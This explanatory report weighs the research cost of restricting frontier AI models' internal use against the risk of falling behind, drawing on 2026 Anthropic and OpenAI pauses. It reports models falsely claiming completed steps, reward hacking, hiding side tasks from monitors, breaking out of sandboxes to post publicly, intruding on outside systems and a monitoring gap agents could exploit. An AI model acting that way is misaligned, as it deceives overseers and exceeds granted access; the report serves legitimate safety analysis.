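# Restricting the internal use of frontier AI models and the risk of falling behind in AI research

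## What does it mean to restrict a model inside the company that built it?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. A handful of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most people encounter them through products such as chatbots, coding tools and services that other firms pay to connect to. Before releasing a model, the company has usually been using it internally for weeks or months. Engineers write code with it, and agents built on it (models that carry out long series of actions on a computer by themselves) run experiments, some of which help build the next model.

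Using a model internally carries risks. A model with access to a company's code, data and computing clusters can damage them, and a model that helps to train its successor can pass on its faults. So a developer may delay, limit or monitor internal use of its strongest model. Here, a company that does so is a "restricted developer", and a competitor that does none of this is its "unrestricted rival". The worry is that restriction slows the company's research and makes its next model weaker, which then slows later research. Whether this worry is justified depends mostly on how large these effects are. But people who argue about their size often mean different things by "internal deployment", "restriction" and "falling behind".

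### Internal deployment, and why it comes first

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) keeps that definition and separates internal deployment from development, when a tool exists but does no work yet. By the second paper's account, a model is internally deployed once it performs tasks and generates value within the company.

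Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to the word "exclusively". They count a model as internally deployed if its developer uses it for "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's AI research, development work or operational infrastructure, even if outsiders can use the model too. They prefer the term "unreleased models" for those that nobody outside can use.

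In this report, internal deployment means a company's use of its own model for its own work, whether or not the model has been released. This wider definition is better for questions about research speed because a model helps the company's researchers as much just after its release as just before. A definition that excluded released models would miss most of that effect. Release still matters because it lets rivals use the model too.

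Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model from Anthropic, followed the usual order of internal use before external release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, an early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour safety review. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and even then gave access only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's alignment risk update for the model describes heavy internal use for coding, data generation and other agentic work. Since staff received an early version in February, the model was already contributing to research while it was still being developed.

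Six weeks is short by older standards. Stix and colleagues collected what little the companies had made public and found that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and kept Voice Engine, a speech model, internal from late 2022 to early 2024. Some models are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that Anthropic staff used heavily in August 2026 but the company had no plan to sell.

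This order is partly due to the time that testing and refinement take, since staff can use a model while that work continues. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, adds a competitive motive. A model that can do the work of engineers and researchers is worth more to its maker if competitors cannot buy it. Stix and colleagues expected this motive to grow until companies kept their best systems to themselves, perhaps for as long as those systems were in use. Model 2 is weak evidence of this, because Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of these.

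### The work such models do

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing the training run) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). Models now take part in both, though unevenly.

Writing and repairing code is the most familiar task. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced it and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days.

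Running experiments is a different sort of task because the model has to act on the results. In Anthropic's standard test of this, the model is given code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats the process. In a more open-ended trial, a group of Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

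Models also generate training data for other models. The AI Frontiers commentary lists the design of reward models, which score a system's outputs during training, among the jobs that laboratories were exploring. Laboratories also use models to evaluate other models. Anthropic, for example, had a separate Claude model judge the answers when it tested whether its systems could pick a better next step than a human researcher.

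How much value a company loses by restricting a model will depend on how much freedom the model had before. Stix and colleagues distinguish three kinds of use: light professional use, such as answering a researcher's questions; work support, where a person hands over part of a task and uses the output; and the "virtual worker", which runs a project and makes its own decisions. Requiring a human to approve every action barely affects a researcher who asks a model questions, but it could remove most of the value of a virtual worker.

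### Five kinds of restriction

A *review before first use* holds a model back until somebody has checked it. All research tasks wait until the review ends, but only once, so the delay does not depend on how long the company uses the model afterwards. The one-day check on Mythos Preview was a review of this kind. Kwon and Casper point out, in discussing regulation, that internal systems can change continuously, through further training and new connections to other systems, with no release dates to mark the changes. A developer that reviewed every new version would therefore face the delay repeatedly.

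A *delay* postpones the internal use of a model that is ready, for instance until better safeguards exist. Coding, experiments, data generation and evaluation all slow down, but they continue because staff still have the previous model. The company loses only the new model's advantage over the previous one, which is much less than the full value of AI assistance. Estimates that compare working with AI to working without it will therefore overstate the loss from a delay.

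A *limit on who or what may use the model* is more selective. Access can extend to the whole company, chosen teams or a few leaders, and Stix and colleagues include other AI systems as possible users. Charnock and colleagues list uses that a developer might prohibit, such as putting code into production autonomously, changing model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and accessing the clusters of chips on which experiments run. Which research slows depends on which users or uses are restricted. A model without access to the clusters can still write code, but people have to launch the experiments. If only the safety team may use the model, safety research continues at the same pace, but researchers working on new capabilities have to use the older system.

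*Monitoring and human approval* often appear together in company policies, but approval takes much more of researchers' time. Software that reads the logs afterwards uses some computing power and hardly any of a researcher's time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of August 2026, describes an expansion of this offline monitoring to most of the company's internal use of frontier agents. Approval in advance puts a person into every cycle of an agent's work, which most affects long autonomous tasks such as chains of experiments. Some of that delay may already exist without any rule. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once its models were producing so much code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how fast the whole can go. Where people already read every change before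 accepting it, formally requiring them to do so adds little delay.

A *full pause* stops all use of a model, stops training, or does both. Anthropic's August post reports a pause of several weeks for higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by reward. Unlike a limit on use, a training pause directly delays the next model, whatever happens to the speed of research. If a company falls behind after a training pause, that doesn't show that restricted use was the cause.

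### The argument in premises

The case against restriction runs as follows.

1. A company's strongest model speeds up its research.
2. Restricting that model forfeits some of the speed.
3. Slower research yields a weaker next model than the company would otherwise have had by the same date.
4. The weaker model speeds up research less, so the model after it falls short as well.
5. Rivals do not restrict their own models.

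The conclusion is that the restricted developer falls behind. The premises do not establish the further claim, which many people add, that it falls further behind with each generation. Under premise 4, a shortfall in one model causes a shortfall in the next, but the second could be smaller. If each were half the size of the one before, the shortfall would soon be negligible.

Most of the argument was in print by the spring of 2025. Stix and colleagues diagrammed the loop, in which AI systems work beside human researchers, the research produces a more capable system, and the company then uses that system as a better automated researcher. They also wrote that the companies furthest ahead would be most able to extend their lead. They meant this chiefly to explain why companies would keep strong models in-house and why outsiders should worry. Their recommendations include checks before internal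 use and tiered access, which are restrictions of the kind premise 2 is about.

Their label for the dynamic, "winner takes all", covers two separate mechanisms. One is the research loop. The other, which they take from the *International AI Safety Report*, is ordinary market economics. A model costs a lot to train and very little to run, so a leader can serve a large market cheaply and leave little for the company in second place. A developer could suffer from either mechanism without the other, and evidence for the market effect is not evidence for the research loop.

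Kwon and Casper supplied premise 3 in January 2026. They wrote that internal deployment is "upstream" of external deployment because what a company does with its models today determines which systems it can offer later and when. They also called the competitive advantages of automating scarce expertise "too valuable to forego". Anthropic addressed premise 5 in a June 2026 essay, conceding that a pause by one laboratory alone would change who the front-runner is, and that whoever carries on while others stop could inherit the lead. Both sources argue from incentives and from how the development process is structured. Anthropic also gives figures, but they describe its own pace, with no restricted company for comparison.

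### A cost, a lasting cost and a growing cost

The statement that restriction makes a company fall behind can mean three things. The first is that research goes more slowly while the restriction is in force. The second is that the company is still behind after the restriction ends. The third and strongest is that the gap keeps growing even after the company can work as freely as its rival. Kwon and Casper's remark about valuable advantages supports only the first claim. Anthropic's point about the front-runner implies a loss of position that might last, and Stix and colleagues' description of leaders pulling away is a claim that the gap grows.

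The condition that the restriction has ended matters because, while a restriction lasts, a company falls a little further behind every month even without any feedback. That gap stops growing when the restriction ends, whereas a compounding gap would keep growing.

There are also two ways to measure how far one developer is behind another. The capability gap is the difference between their models' capabilities at one date. The time lag is how much later one developer reaches a given level than the other. Suppose two developers start at zero and each gains one point a month on some scale of capability. One restricts its model for four months and works at half speed during that time. At the end of the four months it has two points and its rival has four, so the capability gap is two points. It then returns to full speed and reaches four points at the end of month six, two months after its rival,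 so the time lag is two months. If both continue to gain one point a month, the gap and the lag stay the same.

If research doubles in speed for any developer whose own model has reached ten points, the rival speeds up in month ten and the restricted developer in month twelve, when the rival is already at fourteen. The gap has doubled to four points, but the lag is still two months. If both had instead doubled their speed on the same date, for example because both got new chips, the gap would have stayed at two points and the lag would have shrunk to one month. In this simple picture, weaker models alone never lengthen the lag. The lag could grow after the restriction ends only if the restricted developer advanced more slowly from a given level than its rival did from the same level, because of something other than the model, such as lost staff or less computing power.

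## What have developers held back, and what happened to their standing?

The best-documented restrictions of 2026 come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Those with a known length lasted between one day and several weeks. Many limited training rather than internal use, so they are an imperfect test of whether limiting internal use makes a developer fall behind.

### One day for Mythos Preview

Until February 2026, Anthropic let its staff use a new model as soon as a version looked ready in tests during training. Staff could connect the model to coding agents that had considerable freedom to act. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review for Mythos Preview because the model had improved so much during training that the company worried about damage to its infrastructure. During the review, Anthropic let only a small testing group use the model and kept it out of agentic tools such as Claude Code.

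Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests staff had made to coding agents. They also checked whether the model deliberately underperformed in tests of dangerous capabilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights, but it refused. Research leaders reviewed a single recommendation and then lifted the block.

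The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but found that the model sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not. The model was also better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor detecting them.

The most worrying behaviour appeared only after staff across the company began using the model. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. One early version put internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes. In another case, a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation job, and it ended every similar job, including other people's.

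Anthropic says the review missed the worst behaviours because they were rare and arose in long sessions, which its automated tester struggles to imitate. It adds that a small group of testers cannot reproduce the variety of work across a company, and that the one-day limit encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. Anthropic still thinks the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it. It wants to rehearse future reviews on earlier versions of a model, which could make them more thorough without making staff wait longer. Without these rehearsals, a review that caught such problems would probably take more than a day.

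### A pause of undisclosed length

OpenAI went further and withdrew a model after allowing limited, monitored internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes the model, which was built to work on one problem by itself for very long periods. It had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in mathematics.

Earlier models usually gave up at technical barriers, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it was told to post results only to Slack, the company's messaging tool. The rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for posting to GitHub, a public code site. The model spent an hour finding a security flaw in its sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and then posted to GitHub.

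After several such incidents, OpenAI paused internal deployment. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain instructions over longer sessions. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions and can halt a session until the user has looked at it. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before the July post.

OpenAI did not say when this pause began or how long it lasted, so outsiders cannot estimate how much research time the company lost. The restriction did not end completely when access returned. OpenAI calls the first version of its new safeguards "deliberately conservative" and was still adjusting them in July to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

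### OpenAI's halts in July and August

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, lists several separate restrictions that the company then imposed. Some lasted longer than two weeks, although news reports often describe the response as a two-week pause.

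The earliest restriction was on internal use. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Since agents do most of their useful work by running code, this probably affected research more than you would guess from the post's brief description. OpenAI says it restored a narrower way of running code "fairly quickly", but gives no date. It then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

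OpenAI also restricted work on Astra, then an unreleased model. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported a pause in the model's development on the same day, and noted that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. From then on, OpenAI monitored all use of Astra with tools, and it later required its strictest security for any work involving the model. Some training and testing met that standard, but on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so capabilities research presumably waited longer.

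OpenAI also restricted training. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

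OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites outside experts who estimated that the company spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the break-in. OpenAI would have had to spend that money even if it had restricted nothing afterwards.

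The most useful number concerns monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. If the staff on call cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that all this takes roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute it monitors, inference being the running of a trained model. (Fortune describes the figure more loosely, as an extra burden on aspects of training.)

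On a fixed computing budget, a developer that could run 120 agents without monitoring could run only 100 with it, about 17 per cent fewer. Research would probably slow by less than that, because OpenAI does not monitor all its inference in this way and research also depends on people and experiments. But unlike a two-week pause, the slowdown lasts as long as the monitoring does.

### Anthropic's training pauses

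Most of Anthropic's other restrictions affected training. In February, it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after the model began finding ways to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks. In April, it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. During the freeze, it flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments and reinstated those only once its engineers had fixed them. Anthropic describes a freeze on changes, not a halt to training, so the direct delay was at most about a month and may have been much shorter.

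That spring, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training for a time to work on safeguards. Most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer. Moving product engineers mainly slows products, but moving researchers takes time directly from work on the next model. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, presents the engineers' move as a response to security incidents that came to light in July. Anthropic's own account places the move months earlier, so it should not count among the losses caused by the summer pause.

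Anthropic paused some training and testing after the discovery that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. It stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on pre-release models for several weeks while it built software to detect and block escape attempts. It also stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of those models and briefly stopped its own. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, though some environments still needed a manual review or better detection software.

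Anthropic's pause of some training was roughly the same step OpenAI had taken, but the two companies differed on internal use. OpenAI stopped a large class of tool-using work in its research clusters, while Anthropic announced no comparable halt and instead extended its monitoring of agents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) treated the two companies' steps as the same.

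Anthropic published no estimate of the cost. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the training pause plausibly cost much more than the pause in evaluations, and notes that neither company stopped all work.

### The September pause and its end

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past the company's internet restrictions during training. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the agent reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of domain name requests, which computers use to look up internet addresses. OpenAI stopped the training run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was fixed and tested the system further.

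This was the broadest of the year's restrictions, since it covered both building new models and most agentic use of the strongest existing ones. Customers noticed little because ChatGPT and the public API kept running, as 北京商报 reported. OpenAI decided to start a new run with more alignment training rather than resume the affected one. Some of the work put into the old run was therefore lost, though OpenAI did not say how much.

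OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and the internal running of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September, the day of the incident. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to halt development to 25 September. The affected run therefore stopped on 20 September, and the wider halt lasted between six and 11 days.

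During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services, and the company fixed these before restarting training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed with internet access still barred.

The same article describes a review of OpenAI's internal systems that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published on 22 October. They found several further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

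According to Scripps News, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of the model, on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Such a delay does not by itself slow research, because staff may still be able to use the unreleased version.

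### The cases side by side

The table groups the cases by what the developer limited. Some cases appear more than once because a single decision could affect both use and training.

| Limit on | Developer and period | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Anthropic, February | Agentic and general staff use of Mythos Preview | 24 hours |
| Internal use | OpenAI, before 20 July | Internal deployment of the long-horizon model | Undisclosed |
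| Internal use | OpenAI, from July | Frontier models running code or using internet-capable tools in research clusters | Undisclosed; lifted in stages |
| Internal use | OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | At least 11 days for much of it |
| Internal use | OpenAI, September | Tool-using inference with the most capable models | 6 to 11 days |
| Training | Anthropic, February | Mythos Preview training, set back to an earlier point | 3 days of training lost |
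| Training | Anthropic, April | Changes to production training environments | About a month |
| Training | OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | 2 weeks |
| Training | OpenAI, to 28 August | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Longer than 2 weeks |
| Training | Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks; longer for some |
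| Training | OpenAI, September | All training of the most capable models | 6 to 11 days |
| Release | Anthropic, from April | General release of Mythos Preview; partners had access | No end date given at launch |
| Release | OpenAI, August | Release of Astra | Several weeks |
| Release | OpenAI, from 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date given |

The lengths cannot be added together, because OpenAI's July and August restrictions overlapped and most of them left other work running. But frequency matters as well as length. OpenAI's two-week pause and its September pause together stopped some or all reinforcement learning on its latest models for 20 to 25 of the 92 days from July through September. If pauses continued at that rate, they could affect about a quarter of the year's training time, even though each was short.

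More pauses may well follow. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. The length of a future pause is hard to predict, because a company that will resume only after passing safety tests does not know in advance when it will pass. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed this feature of the August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that pacing means laboratories give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay.

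### Astra's lead, and what it leaves open

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in early September, days after the company restarted its largest training run, ahead of the models Epoch AI had scored from Google, Meta and xAI. Anthropic was also coming out of several weeks of restricted training, and it released Claude Fable 5.1 at about the same time.

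OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests also show progress, though they compare Astra only with its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws. OpenAI reports that Astra again did much better than Sol, with far less output.

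OpenAI still had the top-ranked model in September, after the summer restrictions, but this does not show that the restrictions did it no harm.

One reason is timing. Models take months to build, and Astra was already capable enough to cause alarm by 7 August. Some of its training fell within the two-week pause, but OpenAI says the larger runs it held back for longer were meant for future versions of Astra, so delaying them could hardly have weakened the version that topped the index. Any loss would appear in later models, and when OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, it also delayed the independent testing that might have revealed one. The same applies to Fable 5.1. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* suggests that Anthropic had probably finished training it well before release and spent the last few weeks clearing it for deployment.

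The likely effect is also too small to show in a ranking. A developer that made no progress for two weeks would lose about 4 per cent of a year's progress. OpenAI lost less than that in its two-week pause, because smaller training runs and other research continued. Rankings change mainly when somebody releases a model. If a pause delays the release of a new leading model from 1 March to 15 March, anyone who checks the ranking in February or April will see no effect. Even when a developer ranks first, its position doesn't show whether its lead would have been larger without the pause.

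Anthropic was restricting its training during the same summer, so a comparison between the two companies can only show whether one lost more time than the other. If each lost two weeks, neither would fall behind the other, and the comparison would not show the loss.

Google, Meta and xAI would be better comparisons if they had restricted nothing, but outsiders cannot safely assume that, because a company may have restrictions it has not announced. OpenAI revealed the pause of its long-horizon model only after it had restored access, and Anthropic described its April freeze at the end of August.

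Press coverage casts Meta, more clearly than any other company, as the unrestricted rival. In August, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, from the business news site PYMNTS, contrasted the two companies' positions. However, the headline is a journalist's description of Meta's pace, and a company can build quickly while still limiting what its agents may do internally, so it is weak evidence about how Meta handles its own strongest models.

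The ranking is also misleading because strong models lead to restrictions. OpenAI halted Astra work when early evidence pointed to Critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic introduced its 24-hour review because Mythos Preview looked unusually capable during training. A developer with weaker models has less reason to take such measures. Restricted developers will therefore often be near the top of the rankings, even if the restrictions set them back considerably.

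Differences between models also have many causes besides AI help with research. Mythos Preview improved on its predecessors by more than expected from Anthropic's earlier trend. Anthropic attributed that jump to factors other than AI-accelerated research, though it was less confident in its broader conclusion about automated research than it had been for any earlier model. If other factors can produce an advance that large, they could easily hide the loss from a two-week pause. Estimating that loss requires more direct evidence of how much a developer's strongest model speeds up its research.

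## How much does the strongest model speed up AI research?

To work out how much a restriction would slow its AI research, a developer would need to know its research uplift, the factor by which using a model raises the output of that research. If a team with the model does in one month what would otherwise take two, the uplift is 2. Evidence on this is scarce. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, looked for data on how much research effort rises with a model's capability and found almost none. Companies instead publish figures for things that are easier to count, and outside groups test models on particular tasks. The results range from an eightfold increase to no clear effect, largely because people are measuring different things.

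### Code and computing power

The most familiar figure is the share of code that models write. Anthropic says that models wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025 (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). It also says that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

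Both figures measure the amount of code written. If a model builds a test in 2,000 lines where an engineer would have used 500, the line count quadruples but the researchers learn nothing extra. The share of code written by models is a particularly poor guide to how much restricting the strongest model would slow research. Once models write 80 per cent of the code, a better model can add at most 20 percentage points. A company that went back to its previous model might still have that model write most of its code.

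When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running models to write code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. It could have grown from 0.5 to 50 per cent, or from 0.01 to 1 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues take the increase as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. That is a reasonable inference, because OpenAI is running coding models on chips it could otherwise use for experiments. But the figure measures how much OpenAI puts into AI assistance, not how much research it gets in return.

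### Work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which grades tasks on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says the AI "leads", it does most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

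IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. It drew about 15,000 model development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of contribution.

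Even if every task were graded correctly, the index would not measure speed. If a new model needed slightly less direction than the old one on 100 tasks, just enough to move 25 of them from level 3 to level 4, the index would rise by 25 points, even though each of those 25 tasks might take only a little less time. A model may also lead tasks that people would not have bothered to do themselves. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is good evidence that Anthropic's staff now hand over far more of each task, but weak evidence about how much more they discover.

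### What staff report

A more direct method is to ask researchers how much more they get done. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff about Mythos Preview, and the median respondent estimated about four times the output, according to the news site gentic.news. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as the gain from AI as a whole, rather than over Anthropic's previous model.

METR (2026) ran a more careful survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. It asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful work people delivered). The median respondent claimed a threefold gain in speed. The median answers to the three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times.

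The difference arises because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks much faster. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it without AI would have taken much longer, so the gain in speed is large, but the project may hardly have needed a dashboard. METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents estimated how long their current tasks would take without AI, which would raise their answers. Value is the better measure for judging whether a company will fall behind, because producing dashboards of little value faster doesn't put a rival ahead.

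There are also reasons to doubt the lower figures. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew how badly people had judged their own productivity. METR examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public work it could see, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. METR found most of its respondents through GitHub, universities and its own contacts, so the answers may not apply to frontier companies, where staff can use models before anyone else.

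### Randomised trials of coding

METR distrusts self-reports partly because of its own trial in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. People still cite the slowdown, though the tools tested are now well over a year old.

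A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced the time per task by 18 per cent among the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and by 4 per cent among the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase for returning developers and from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase for new recruits.

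METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the gain. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some participants also ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken.

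The trials still give some reason to doubt a fourfold gain, since they are the only evidence here with a proper comparison group. But they cover routine work on open-source software with 2025 tools, so they are weak evidence about how much an unreleased model speeds up a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026.

### Tests on research tasks

Models do best on research problems that a computer can score. Claude agents improved performance by 97 per cent in the Anthropic trial where they studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers with a similar amount of time managed 23 per cent, according to a review by IFP, a US think tank. Agents in such a test can try an idea, see the score and try again, without having to decide what counts as a good result.

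In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions with no automatic score. These were the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Neither paper had been published, so the agents could not look up the findings.

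For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for experiments and full web access. It had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agent's papers from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans had to fix only one technical obstacle, a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

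The failures were in judgement. Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors', then rejected them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. A second copy of the model, acting as a reviewer, rejected every draft and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents needed to rethink the research, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both finished with more than half their model credit unspent.

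Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers is a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. It is also unclear how much of frontier AI development resembles this kind of research. Much of it may consist of raising a model's score on a fixed measure, which agents do well.

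Both models now have stronger successors, but Chan, Winter and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

These tests measure what an agent can do alone. A company whose researchers choose the direction and leave the engineering to agents could gain a great deal from the same model. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol saved its researchers several weeks by helping with the later training of a smaller model. But human judgement still takes as long as before, which limits how much the whole project can speed up (Amdahl's law).

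### From faster coding to faster research

If each step of a research project has to wait for the one before, the project takes as long as all its steps added together. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them and analysing the results. Suppose a project takes ten days without AI, four of them spent on code. The table shows what happens if one model makes the coding three times as fast, a newer one makes it four times as fast, and neither affects anything else.

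| Step | Days without AI | Days with the older model | Days with the newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and planning | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Writing and debugging code | 4 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Running experiments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Analysing results | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 7.3 | 7 |

The newest model codes four times as fast, which cuts coding from four days to one and the whole project from ten days to seven. That speeds up the research by a factor of only 1.4. Even if coding took no time, the other steps would still take six days, and the research would speed up by a factor of 1.7. Better coding models therefore bring smaller and smaller gains unless they also help with other steps.

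The sum leaves out that a researcher can start a second project while the first one's experiments are running, so not all of the waiting is lost time. But the second project needs chips too, and its experiments will have to queue if the company's clusters are full. Training a frontier model can also take three months or more, and faster coding does not shorten the run.

Models can also speed up the other steps, and there are signs that they have begun to. If the newest model also halved the time for planning and analysis, the project would take five and a half days, about 1.8 times as fast as without AI. The overall speedup depends mostly on how many of the steps a model helps with.

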